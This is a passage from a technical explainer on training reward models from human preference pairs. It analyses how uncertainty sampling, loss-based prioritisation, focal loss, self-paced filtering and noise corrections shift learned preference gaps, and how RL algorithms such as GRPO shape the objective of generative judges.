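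A non-convex objective can have several local minima or flat regions, so the outcome can depend on where training starts. In the two-feature example, a model that starts at θ = 2 predicts gaps of 2 and 6. A threshold of 1.5 excludes both kinds of pair, so the model never updates. In a neural reward model, training on other pairs may still correct a confident error through shared features. The greatest risk is an error across a whole group of similar pairs when the model is confident about all of them.

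Some combinations of score and loss keep the objective convex. Liu and Li show this for a squared margin loss with query probability 1/(1 + μ|s|) when μ is at most 1. For such combinations and a model with no misspecification, their upper bound on excess error is no higher than the corresponding bound for random labelling with the same expected number of labels. It is 27% lower when the average query probability is half the maximum. That figure compares bounds, not measured errors. Log loss with the usual uncertainty scores does not meet the convexity condition.

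*Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2021) presents a sampling function designed to make convergence provable. Liu and Li note that the guarantee requires strictly linearly separable data, meaning that some linear model predicts every label correctly. Preference data are not separable if two annotators disagree about the same pair.

### Fitting the order instead of the gaps

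Uncertainty sampling sometimes beats training on all the data. In text-classification experiments from 1994, classifiers trained on 999 uncertain examples did better on average in six of ten categories than classifiers trained on all 319,463. Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*, explain how this can happen. The zero-one loss is the share of labels a model predicts wrongly, which for preference pairs is the share of labels that contradict the model's ordering.

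They study a learner that keeps every label and refits the model after each new one, which is closer to real annotation projects than taking a single gradient step per label. Before a new label arrives, the parameters already minimise the loss on the old labels, so the gradient of that loss is zero. The refit therefore moves the parameters along the gradient for the new example, rescaled by a matrix that reflects the curvature of the accumulated loss (the "preconditioning" in the title).

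The new example comes from a narrow window around a gap of zero, where the loss is nearly a straight line, so each label pushes with almost the same strength. The net push depends on how many labels near the boundary favour each side. These counts also determine how the zero-one loss changes when the boundary moves, so the average step follows the gradient of a smoothed zero-one loss, which approaches the exact zero-one loss as the window narrows.

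The proof requires a loss that is exactly linear near zero. A smoothed hinge loss meets this requirement, but the logistic loss used with the Bradley-Terry model does not. Mussmann and Liang state that dropping the assumption adds an error of order r²/a, where r is the width of the window and a is the share of examples inside it. If a shrinks in proportion to r, so does the error. The result is a reasonable approximation for narrow windows but a poor one for a threshold of 1.5, because the slope of the logistic loss varies in magnitude between 0.18 and 0.82 across that window. Their proof that refitting reduces the smoothed loss also requires strong regularisation and a loss that is convex in the parameters, and the loss of a neural reward model is not convex.

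The experiments used logistic loss despite the assumption. The synthetic data had four local minima, with error rates of about 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Uncertainty sampling ended in any of the four, depending on the two labelled examples it started from, while minimising the logistic loss with random sampling gave an error of about 20%. Mussmann and Liang then ran 2,860 trials on 22 real datasets, with initial random samples of 2 to 7,000 examples. On most datasets, uncertainty sampling had a higher average error than random sampling for most initial sample sizes. Larger initial samples reduced both the error and its variation, so developers who use uncertainty sampling have good reason to start with a large random sample.

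Even when uncertainty sampling lowers the zero-one loss, the benefit depends on how the developer uses the reward model. In the two-feature example, every positive θ orders both kinds of pair correctly and contradicts the same 28% of labels, so θ = 0.50 and θ = 0.58 have the same zero-one loss. The difference between them matters for policy training with a KL penalty, but not for picking the best of several sampled answers.

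### Label noise and model ignorance

A prediction near one half can mean that annotators are evenly split (aleatoric uncertainty) or that the model was trained on too few similar pairs to predict which answer they prefer (epistemic uncertainty). More labels reduce only epistemic uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds, recommends collecting more labels when epistemic uncertainty dominates and recording more information about each example when aleatoric uncertainty does. For preference pairs, that information might include who the annotator was or what the user wanted.

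The predicted gap alone cannot separate the two causes. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, notes that scores based on the gap capture uncertainty about the preference but not uncertainty about the reward. Measuring uncertainty about the reward requires several plausible reward functions. The most common approach is an ensemble, often a set of small output networks that share one language model and start from different random values. Another is the Laplace approximation, which places a bell-shaped distribution around the fitted parameters. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a network that represents a distribution over reward functions.

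Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed a score called BALD, which measures how much a label is expected to reveal about the parameters:

information gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions.

The subtraction removes the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew the right parameters. In the table, two ensemble members each predict the probability that annotators prefer answer A.

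| Pair | Predictions | Entropy of the average | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 and 0.98 | 0.10 | 0 |

Ordinary uncertainty sampling treats pairs 1 and 2 alike, while information gain skips pair 1 because both members predict that annotators are split on it. On pair 3, the members agree about the winner but predict gaps of 2.94 and 0.20. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) obtained good classification accuracy with a score that is zero whenever plausible models agree on the likeliest label. That score would skip pair 3, although the difference between the predicted gaps matters greatly for policy training. If annotators in fact prefer B on pair 4, none of these scores will reveal the error, because both members make it.

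Houlsby and colleagues tested BALD against eight other methods, including random selection. On an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points at the decision boundary, entropy-based selection did badly, as did a committee method that counted members' votes but ignored their confidence. But on many real datasets, entropy did as well as BALD. They took this as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. Human preferences are noisier, so entropy is likely to waste more labels on them. They also extended BALD to preference pairs by applying it to the difference between two items' scores, and this version was among the best methods on three preference tasks.

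The distinction between ignorance and noise matters more as a model improves. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) examined datasets with repeated labels, where the share of annotators choosing each label is known. When models were trained on these shares instead of single labels, the median portion of the expected loss that a better model could remove fell from 0.59 to 0.37, and the correlation between this removable part and the total loss fell from 0.95 to 0.76. At a correlation of 0.95, total uncertainty is a good substitute for ignorance, but once the model comes close to the annotators' split, much of the remaining uncertainty is noise.

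Repeated labels on preference pairs would allow the same check for reward models. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) assembled four preference datasets with several annotations per comparison. But each extra label on the same pair uses money that could have bought a label on a new one.

Comparisons don't determine the overall level of a reward model's scores, so members of an ensemble can give different scores while agreeing on the preference. Suppose one member gives two answers scores of 3 and 2, and another gives them 1 and 0. Both predict a gap of 1 and a preference of 73%. But *RewardUQ* calculates a separate interval for each answer's score and combines the two to bound the preference. With intervals of one standard deviation either side of the mean, the bounds here would be 14% and 98%. *RewardUQ* limits this problem by adding a penalty to the training loss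 that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. Measuring the spread of the gaps instead avoids the problem.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, combine ignorance with closeness to a tie. Their greedy rule queries the pair with the largest value of

width of the confidence interval − |predicted gap|,

where the width is measured from the centre to one end. A pair with a predicted gap of 3 and a width of 2 scores −1, because its order is already clear. A pair with a gap of 0.2 and a width of 0.5 scores 0.3 and takes priority, although a rule based on width alone would choose the other pair. In an example with d unrelated pairs, one of them a near-tie with gap ε, they prove that the number of labels needed grows roughly as d + 1/ε² under their rule and d/ε² under a width-based rule. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, and leaving out constants and logarithms,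 that is 200 against 10,000.

The proof assumes a correctly specified model, and the goal is to order every pair correctly. Under that goal, many labels go to near-ties, where annotators disagree most and a mistake loses the least reward. Choosing the wrong answer when the true gap is 0.1 loses only 0.1 of reward. If the developer cares mainly about policy quality, some of those labels would be more useful on pairs with large but uncertain gaps.

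Scores that measure ignorance don't depend on the label either, so they preserve the best prediction for a single pair as long as the learner keeps querying it. They still move the compromise in a misspecified model, sometimes in the opposite direction from ordinary uncertainty sampling. In the two-feature example, if the learner has a narrow distribution over θ, information gain is roughly proportional to x²q(1 − q), because uncertainty about θ affects the gap more when x is 3. Querying in proportion to information gain raises θ to about 0.64, whereas querying in proportion to q(1 − q) lowered it to 0.54. Always choosing the pair with the highest information gain would select only x = 3 pairs and give θ = 0.67.

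With more labels, the members of such an ensemble all converge on the same compromise, so their disagreement disappears even though their predictions are still wrong. Information gain also doesn't account for where accuracy matters. *Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data* (2024) points out that the example that reveals most about the parameters may not help most on a different test distribution. According to *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, the ideal score depends on how a new label would change the retrained model, and calculating that takes much more computation.

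### When no effective objective exists

The equivalent loss for a preference pair exists because the query probability and the loss both depend on a single predicted gap. Liu and Li give the general condition for smooth functions. For every two parameters i and j,

(∂U/∂θ_i)(∂ℓ/∂θ_j) = (∂U/∂θ_j)(∂ℓ/∂θ_i).

This means the gradient of U must point in the same or the opposite direction as the gradient of ℓ wherever the gradient of ℓ is nonzero. If the parameters change gradually while the loss on an example stays the same, the query probability must also stay the same.

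Selecting pairs by ensemble disagreement violates the condition. Suppose two members predict different gaps for a pair, both train on its label, and the query probability grows with their disagreement. Raising either gap towards the label lowers the loss. But raising the larger gap increases the disagreement, while raising the smaller one reduces it, so the gradients of the loss and the query probability cannot be parallel. The condition can also fail when annotators choose the best of several answers, because the prediction then depends on more than one gap.

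A closed loop through the parameter values shows why no loss function can describe such training. In this example, a separate network output sets the query probability and does not enter the log loss. The gap starts at 0 and the query probability at 1. Raising the gap to 1 in favour of the preferred answer lowers the supposed equivalent loss by 0.38. Lowering the query probability to 0.1 then leaves the equivalent loss unchanged, because the log loss has no slope in that direction. Returning the gap to 0 raises the equivalent loss by only 0.038. Restoring the query probability to 1 returns every parameter to its starting value, but the equivalent loss is now 0.34 lower, which is impossible because a function has only one value at each point.

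Training may still converge without an effective objective. If the model class can represent the true preferences, the average update from every pair is zero once the model matches them, whatever the query probabilities. A misspecified model has no fixed point that holds under every selection rule, and its parameters could in principle keep cycling.

Liu and Li also describe a score that guarantees an effective objective even when predictions involve several gaps. If the query probability is proportional to L, the expected loss on an example over its possible labels, the average step follows L∇L, which is the gradient of ½L². *On the Convergence of Loss and Uncertainty-based Active Learning Algorithms* (2023) extends the convergence analysis to any continuous increasing function of L. But the learner has to estimate L before it sees a label, and L includes label noise. Even with perfect predictions,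 L is 0.69 for an evenly split pair and 0.37 for one with an 88% preference, so the rule would keep querying the evenly split pair almost twice as often.

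## Favouring or postponing pairs according to their labels

Uncertainty sampling chooses pairs before anyone has labelled them, so it cannot favour one label over the other. After labelling, developers often select pairs by their loss. Because the loss depends on the label, this selection changes the fitted probability even if the network could fit every pair perfectly.

When the priority depends only on the current loss, the effective objective is easy to find. If training draws labelled pairs in proportion to w(ℓ), the average step follows w(ℓ)∇ℓ, which is the gradient of

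F(ℓ) = ∫ w(u) du, taken from 0 to ℓ.

If a rule favours pairs with large losses, F rises ever more steeply and penalises bad predictions more than the log loss does. F levels off if the rule postpones or drops those pairs instead.

### Sampling in proportion to the loss

If the priority is ℓ^α, as in prioritised replay, then F is ℓ^(1+α)/(1+α). With α = 1, training minimises half the squared log loss.

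Let a share p of the labels on a pair favour answer A, so that the true gap is d = ln[p/(1 − p)]. Let g be the learned gap and q = σ(g). A label for A has loss ln(1 + e^(−g)) and pushes the gap up with strength 1 − q. A label for B has loss ln(1 + e^g) and pushes it down with strength q. The pushes cancel when

p [ln(1 + e^(−g))]^α (1 − q) = (1 − p) [ln(1 + e^g)]^α q.

Since p/(1 − p) = e^d and q/(1 − q) = e^g, taking logarithms gives

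**d = g + α ln[ln(1 + e^g) / ln(1 + e^(−g))].**

| True preference | True gap | Learned with α = 0.6 | Learned with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 55% (gap 0.22) | 54% (gap 0.17) |
| 80% | 1.39 | 68% (gap 0.74) | 64% (gap 0.57) |
| 95% | 2.94 | 83% (gap 1.59) | 77% (gap 1.21) |
| 99% | 4.60 | 92% (gap 2.50) | 87% (gap 1.91) |

At a learned gap of 0.57, a label for B has more than twice the loss of a label for A. With α = 1, B labels make up 20% of the data but 36% of the draws, so the model fits a 64% share of A labels instead of 80%. Since most pairs have only one label, the 80% in practice describes a group of pairs that the network treats alike.

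The right-hand side of the formula is zero at g = 0 and rises with g, so the preferred answer in every pair still scores higher, and stronger preferences still get larger gaps. This ordering is enough for picking the best of several answers, but in policy training with β = 0.1, the multiplier on the odds of A over B falls from about a million to about 290.

With α = 1, the shrinkage is close to uniform. The true gap is between 2.41 and 2.44 times the learned gap in every row of the table, so a developer could undo most of the shrinkage by lowering β from 0.1 to 0.041. Many developers tune β by trial and error and might make this correction without knowing why it is needed. But the correction fails if prioritised sampling is applied to only part of the data. If it is applied to the safety pairs but not the everyday pairs, no single β suits both, because the safety gaps shrink while the everyday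 gaps keep their size.

Training can also prioritise labels by the error in the predicted probability. If it draws each label in proportion to (1 − the probability the model gave that label)^γ, the same balancing argument gives d = (1 + γ)g. With γ = 1, every gap halves, so an 80% preference becomes 67%.

A hard threshold on the error can do much more harm. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a filter that keeps an augmented pair only if a baseline model's prediction differs from the pair's target label by more than 0.2. Suppose the baseline gives A a probability of 0.85 and 80% of the labels favour A. The filter would remove the labels for A, which differ from the prediction by 0.15, and keep those for B, which differ by 0.85, so all the remaining labels would favour B. In the paper, the filter applies only to the augmented pairs, and the original preference data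 stay in the training set, which limits the risk.

### Focal loss

Focal loss puts a similar emphasis on hard examples into the loss function. Lin and colleagues introduced it in 2017 for detecting objects in images, where easy examples vastly outnumber hard ones. For a label to which the model gives probability v, the loss is

−(1 − v)^γ ln v.

With γ = 0 this is the log loss. As γ grows, labels that the model already predicts well count for less. The software differentiates the factor (1 − v)^γ, unlike a sampling priority, so training can also lower the loss by making the factor smaller.

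Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that a model minimising focal loss picks the right winner but can give the wrong probability. With two classes, as in a preference pair, it is underconfident for any γ above 0 unless the true split is even or unanimous. An 80% preference becomes 69% with γ = 1 and 63% with γ = 2, and the reward gap falls from 1.39 to 0.78 and 0.52 respectively.

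They also found a formula that recovers the true probability. The derivative of the focal loss is −φ(v)/v, where

φ(v) = (1 − v)^γ − γ(1 − v)^(γ−1) v ln v.

For a preference pair, the average loss is lowest when p φ(q)/q = (1 − p) φ(1 − q)/(1 − q). Solving for p, with h(v) = v/φ(v), gives

p = h(q) / [h(q) + h(1 − q)].

With γ = 2 and a learned probability of 0.627, h is 1.754 for A and 0.437 for B, so the formula gives 0.80. The formula corrects the probability for a pair, but policy training needs a score for each answer. For γ = 2, multiplying all the scores by about 2.7 gives nearly the same correction, because the shrinkage is again almost uniform for preferences up to 99%.

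The formula assumes that training reached the minimum. In a simulated three-class problem, Charoenphakdee and colleagues recovered the true probabilities almost exactly with the formula, while dividing the network's outputs by a fitted constant left a large error. On real images, the formula improved the probabilities for a large dataset of house numbers but worsened them for the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset under standard training. Large networks trained on few examples tend to be overconfident, and the focal loss's underconfidence partly cancelled this. The same could easily happen with a reward model trained on one label per pair, so a developer should check the predicted probabilities on held-out pairs with repeated labels before applying any correction.

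Reward-model developers use several versions of this loss. *AdaJudge* (2026) trains with a focal Bradley-Terry loss and also weights each pair by the square root of the recorded preference strength. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a version that reduces a pair's weight to [2(1 − v)]^γ if the model already ranks the pair correctly and leaves it at 1 otherwise.

This one-sided version shrinks strong preferences but can exaggerate weak ones. If we ignore the separate penalty term in the InternLM2 loss, γ = 2 turns an 80% preference into 74% but a 55% preference into 63%. For an evenly split pair, predictions of 39% and 61% minimise the loss equally well, because the loss falls quickly as soon as the prediction moves away from 50% in either direction. The model then learns a preference that the annotators don't have, and its direction depends on where training started.

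*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared loss functions on a 27-billion-parameter reward model. On RewardBench, the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss averaged 93.8, focal loss 93.6 and its one-sided version 93.4. The theory predicts similar averages because RewardBench checks only whether a model scores the better answer higher. The results therefore don't show whether the gaps between the answers' scores were right.

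### Dropping pairs with large losses

Self-paced learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2010, starts with examples that have small losses and adds harder ones later. It gives each example i a weight v(i) between 0 and 1 and minimises

Σ [v(i) ℓ(i) − λ v(i)]

over both the weights and the model's parameters. The number λ acts as a cutoff. For fixed losses, the best weight is 1 if ℓ(i) is below λ and 0 otherwise. Substituting these weights turns each term into min(ℓ(i), λ) − λ. Since the final −λ is a constant, **dropping every loss above λ is the same as minimising the capped loss min(ℓ, λ)**.

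Meng, Zhao and Jiang (2015), in *What Objective Does Self-paced Learning Indeed Optimize?*, prove this for a family of weighting schemes. Self-paced learning usually alternates between choosing the weights and retraining the model. Whenever the weight falls as the loss rises, F is concave in the loss, so F's tangent at the current loss never lies below F. Retraining with fixed weights minimises the sum of these tangents, so no round can increase the capped loss.

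When annotators disagree about a pair, the cap can make the reward model learn the majority preference as if it were unanimous. If 80% of the labels prefer A, the average log loss at the correct gap of 1.39 is 0.50. As the gap grows without limit, the loss on the A labels goes to zero and the loss on the B labels stays at the cap, λ, so the average approaches 0.2λ. This is lower than 0.50 when λ is below about 2.5, and the global optimum is then an infinite gap.

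Smaller minorities lose their influence on the global optimum at higher cutoffs. A 10% minority has no influence when λ is below 3.25, and a 40% minority has none when λ is below 1.68.

Whether training reaches the global optimum depends on the starting point. With λ = 2 and a starting gap of zero, both kinds of label have losses below the cutoff, so the gap rises to 1.39 and stays there. If the gap starts above 1.85, the B labels have losses above 2 and drop out, and the gap grows without limit. With λ = 1.5 and a starting gap of zero, the B labels drop out when the gap passes 1.25, before it reaches the correct value.

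Training can drop the majority's labels in the same way. With λ = 1.5, a model whose initial gap is 2 in favour of B drops every label for A. The gap then keeps growing, even though 80% of the annotators chose A.

Reducing weights gradually can eliminate labels that a hard cutoff would keep. Meng and colleagues also analyse a scheme in which the weight falls linearly from 1 at zero loss to 0 at λ, which gives the effective loss ℓ − ℓ²/(2λ) below the cutoff. With λ = 3, a hard cutoff keeps both kinds of label on the 80% pair, and the best gap is 1.39. The linear weights have no balance point for this pair, and training from a gap of zero weakens the B labels until only the A labels count.

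### Pairs that return and pairs that never do

Self-paced learning normally raises the cutoff λ as training goes on. If λ eventually exceeds every loss, the effective objective becomes the ordinary log loss again. For a single pair this loss has only one minimum, so with enough further training the gap returns to 1.39. In that case, postponement affects the gap only during training, while a permanent filter also changes its final value.

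Raising the cutoff does not guarantee that an excluded pair returns. Suppose λ starts at 1.5, the B labels drop out, and the gap reaches 5. The developer then raises λ to 3 and leaves it there. The global optimum under the new cutoff is the correct gap of 1.39, but the B labels remain excluded because their loss is now about 5. If training had started with λ = 3 and a gap of zero, it would have reached the correct gap.

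Even after the labels return, the correction can be slow. At a gap of 5, the net push back towards 1.39 has a strength of only 0.19, and many training schedules have reduced the step size by then. A reward model trained on each pair only once may never get enough steps to complete the correction. Because a neural network has many local minima, the early pairs can also affect which solution training finds, even if training uses every pair by the end.

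*Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) orders pairs in this way for a reward model trained on AI judgements. It builds pairs at several levels of difficulty and presents the easy ones first, so the hard pairs come later but are still used. The reason given is that the AI annotator, a 70-billion-parameter language model, labels hard pairs less accurately.

### Wrong labels and minority views

The reason to postpone or drop pairs with large losses is that some labels are wrong. Annotators get tired, misread a question or click the wrong button. *PaTaRM* (2025) retrained a Bradley-Terry reward model on data with randomly flipped labels. The model's best accuracy fell steadily as the share of flipped labels rose, and under heavy corruption it was no better than chance.

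A pair whose label contradicts a well-trained model is more likely than average to be mislabelled. Meng and colleagues attribute the robustness of self-paced learning to its capped loss, which is flat above the cutoff, so outliers there have no influence on the model. They tested this on 91,223 videos in 239 categories, with unreliable labels taken from the videos' titles and descriptions.

| Method | Precision in the top 5 | Mean average precision |
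|---|---|---|
| Training on all the videos | 0.782 | 0.469 |
| Self-paced learning | 0.793 | 0.414 |
| Self-paced learning with a ranking of label reliability | 0.889 | 0.533 |

Ordinary self-paced learning barely improved the top results and worsened the overall ranking. The large gain came from outside information about which groups of videos probably had reliable labels. In this test, a model's own loss was a poor indicator of label errors, even though every video had a correct answer.

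Preferences make the problem harder because a pair may have no single correct answer. If 80% of the labels on a kind of pair favour A, it could be that everyone prefers A and a fifth of the labels are mistakes, or that a fifth of the annotators really prefer B. The label counts are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell which is true.

A correction for known error rates makes the ambiguity visible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the loss for Robust DPO, a version of direct preference optimization that assumes each label has the same probability ε of being flipped:

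[(1 − ε) × loss with the recorded label − ε × loss with the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε).

If the true preference is 80% and a tenth of the labels are flipped, the data show 74%. With ε = 0.1, the formula restores 80% on average without dropping any pairs. But if the data show 80% and every label is correct, the same setting fits 87.5%. With ε = 0.2 on the same data, the formula treats every B label as a mistake, and the gap grows without limit. The guide puts most real error rates between 0.05 and 0.2, a range that includes both settings.

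*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) avoids estimating a flip rate by changing the loss function. A loss is symmetric if its values for the two possible labels add to a constant. If 80% of a pair's labels favour A, the average symmetric loss is 0.6 times the loss for an A label plus a constant, so the reward gap that minimises it is the same as if every label favoured A. A minority of wrong labels therefore does not change which response wins, but the model cannot learn the size of the majority from this loss.

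*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to finding wrong labels in reward-model data. Its method, SelectiveRM, compares each label with the model's predictions for answers with similar embeddings. It matches labels to predictions so as to minimise the sum of text distance and prediction error, and leaves a set fraction of the labels unmatched, so that they don't affect the update. The method therefore excludes labels that contradict the pattern among similar examples, which is better evidence of a mistake than a large loss alone.

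The SelectiveRM experiments used ratings of single answers, reduced to two classes, and flipped some training labels but no test labels. SelectiveRM cut the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on the HelpSteer dataset and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Co-teaching, which selects examples with small losses, reduced it only to 0.080 and 0.082. Policies trained with the SelectiveRM reward models also did better on three safety benchmarks.

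These results show that the method can find errors that the experimenters inserted, but not that it spares minority views, because the theory assumes one true value for every answer and counts any label that conflicts with those values as noise. Pan and colleagues also ran a standard error-detection tool on five public datasets. It flagged between 1% and 6% of the labels in three of them, but 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, both of which have human annotators. If 48% of a dataset's labels had been flipped at random, the labels would carry almost no information about preferences. Much of what the tool flagged is therefore more likely to be disagreement or close calls than random errors.

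Better evidence of whether a label is a mistake or a real preference has to come from something other than the loss. Asking the same annotator again would help, since they are more likely to repeat a real preference than a mistake. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 pipeline, Liu and colleagues have a language model describe how objective and how controversial each pair is, and human annotators follow different guidelines depending on the description. A developer could use such descriptions to apply an error filter to questions of fact but not to questions of taste.

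### Results from preference training

Most recent tests of these filters use direct preference optimization (DPO). In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) split a preference dataset in half, train on one half and measure the loss on the other, so that no pair is scored by a model that has memorised its label. They average each pair's loss over three random splits to estimate its difficulty. Their method, Selective DPO, then trains on the easier half of the data, from easy to hard.

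In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard pairs. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them. Larger models could use more of the data. The best share was 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 81% for one with 14 billion. They conclude that the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity.

They reject wrong labels as the main explanation, because flipping the labels on the hardest 40% of the pairs did not prevent the drop in performance. But that test doesn't rule out disagreement among annotators, because if they are almost evenly split on a group of pairs, the flipped labels are no more consistent than the originals.

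*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) retested Selective DPO in more settings. The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 prompts. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Tested by | Model and data | Win rate, DPO → Selective DPO | Length-controlled win rate, DPO → Selective DPO |
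|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 12.5% → 28.9% | 15.1% → 27.1% |
| Gao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 15.5% → 25.3% | 18.2% → 24.9% |
| Pang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 16.8% → 30.4% | 9.4% → 8.9% |
| Pang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 4.7% → 5.5% | 5.1% → 3.9% |
| Pang and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | 3.6% → 5.6% | 2.4% → 3.1% |
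| Pang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Argilla-7k | 12.2% → 5.2% | 2.9% → 3.6% |
| Pang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20.3% → 1.1% | 19.5% → 3.3% |

The large gains did not carry over reliably. On Llama-3-8B with UltraFeedback, the raw win rate nearly doubled but the length-controlled rate fell slightly, so much of that gain probably came from longer answers. Gao and colleagues list a bias towards long responses as a limitation.

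Pang and colleagues propose keeping the hard pairs but changing how the model learns from them. They count a pair as hard when an AI judge gave its two answers similar ratings. Their method, MixDPO, first trains on the pairs with larger rating differences, using the usual DPO loss. It then trains the model to imitate the preferred answer in the roughly 7,400 pairs with a difference below 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, this raised the AlpacaEval win rate to 36.7% and the length-controlled rate to 14.4%. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an AI judge, MixDPO did worse than plain DPO on the same model (16.6% against 20.4%). Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 cut the AlpacaEval win rate to 2.6%.

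Filtering by rating difference favours the answer that wins more often, even when the cutoff is the same for both answers. Suppose a judge's rating difference varies around 1.39 with logistic noise, so A wins 80% of the time. Dropping every difference between −1 and 1 removes 58% of the verdicts for B but only 26% of the verdicts for A. Of the remaining verdicts, 88% favour A, and the fitted gap rises from 1.39 to 1.96.

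Other methods keep every pair but change the weights. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reverses the focal loss by multiplying the log loss by v^γ, so that pairs the model ranks wrongly count for less. With γ = 0.05, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 18.6% to 20.1% for Mistral-7B and from 47.5% to 49.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Emphasising wrongly ranked pairs, as the original focal loss does, gave worse results than plain DPO. The distortion is slight at such a small γ, since the model learns an 80% preference as about 82%.

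*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reduces the weight of pairs whose margins would change a lot if the model changed slightly. Deliberately flipped labels were more common among these pairs. The method beat other noise-resistant losses whether the flips were random or depended on answer length.

Down-weighting easy pairs can help too. *DA-DPO* (2026) does this to reduce made-up details from models that answer questions about images. It worked better than removing the easy pairs, which gave no consistent improvement at any filtering rate and narrowed the range of examples the model saw.

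AI judges produced most of these benchmark scores, and a judge that returns one verdict per comparison cannot show whether a filter has erased a minority view. *Skywork-Reward* tested a filter of this kind on reward models themselves. Adding a set of adversarial safety pairs to the training data hurt the model's general accuracy more than it improved safety. The developers therefore kept only the adversarial pairs that an earlier version of the model already ranked correctly, which is equivalent to dropping those with a loss above ln 2, or about 0.69. Safety scores improved with almost no decline in other scores, but the final model never trained on the adversarial pairs that the earlier version had got wrong.

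## Judges trained by reinforcement learning on filtered prompts

Without a selection rule, the log loss fits the true share of labels. Many recent reward models are not trained with this loss. These models, called generative reward models or judges, are language models that read a question and two answers, write out their reasoning, and finish with a verdict or a score for each answer. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning. The judge writes several judgements of the same pair and receives a reward for each one that agrees with the recorded label, and the update makes the rewarded judgements more likely. The objective therefore depends on the algorithm that turns rewards into updates, which may not preserve the share of labels even if training uses every pair.

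### Training data for judges

In *JudgeLRM* (2025), an early example, the judge reasons about both answers and then scores each from 1 to 10. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise. It uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares each sampled judgement with the others for the same pair. Its 22,000 training pairs are synthetic. A language model writes the worse answer by responding to a distorted version of the instruction or by getting a maths problem wrong, so the labels contain no annotator disagreement. Training raised the 70-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 65.7% to 72.9% on pairs with a checkable answer, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on human preferences. The 8-billion-parameter judge gained about four points on both.

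Other developers train on recorded preferences and filter them. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) first fine-tune their judge on sampled judgements, discarding those that contradict the label and every pair that the model judges correctly each time. They then apply GRPO. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) use about 26,000 pairs to train a judge that can run code. During training, they drop any pair whose sampled judgements are all correct or all wrong.

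In *CE-RM*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) filtered much more heavily. They had a small model judge each pair in a public preference dataset several times, and kept the 29,000 pairs that it got right at most 60% of the time. They balanced the topics, which left 12,000 pairs, and had a much larger model judge these under three sets of criteria. They kept the 5,700 pairs for which the larger model scored the preferred answer higher every time under at least one set.

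### The function that training climbs

Let t be the probability that the judge's next judgement matches the recorded label. Davis and Recht (2025) proved in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that common algorithms with right-or-wrong rewards use gradient ascent to increase the average of h(t), where h is an increasing function that depends on how the algorithm weights its samples.

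Each algorithm samples a group of judgements and raises or lowers the log probability of each one in proportion to a weight. The gradient of a log probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability. Each judgement is sampled with that same probability, so the division cancels on average. Plain REINFORCE gives correct judgements a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0, so its average step is the gradient of t, and h(t) = t.

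Rejection sampling discards the wrong judgements and averages over the correct ones. This divides the step ∇t by the share of correct judgements, which is about t, the probability that a judgement is correct. The result, ∇t/t, is the gradient of ln t. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which is about √(t(1 − t)). Subtracting the mean doesn't change the direction of the average step, but dividing by the standard deviation makes the step the gradient of 2 arcsin √t.

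| Algorithm | h(t) | Slope at t = 0.1 | Slope at t = 0.5 | Slope at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain REINFORCE | t | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling, many samples | ln t | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| GRPO, many samples | 2 arcsin √t | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h over plain t. They argue that if the model is flexible enough, every increasing h has the same optimum, which is answering correctly every time. This holds for a maths problem but not for a judge whose labels conflict, because no verdict agrees with all of them.

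### Labels that disagree

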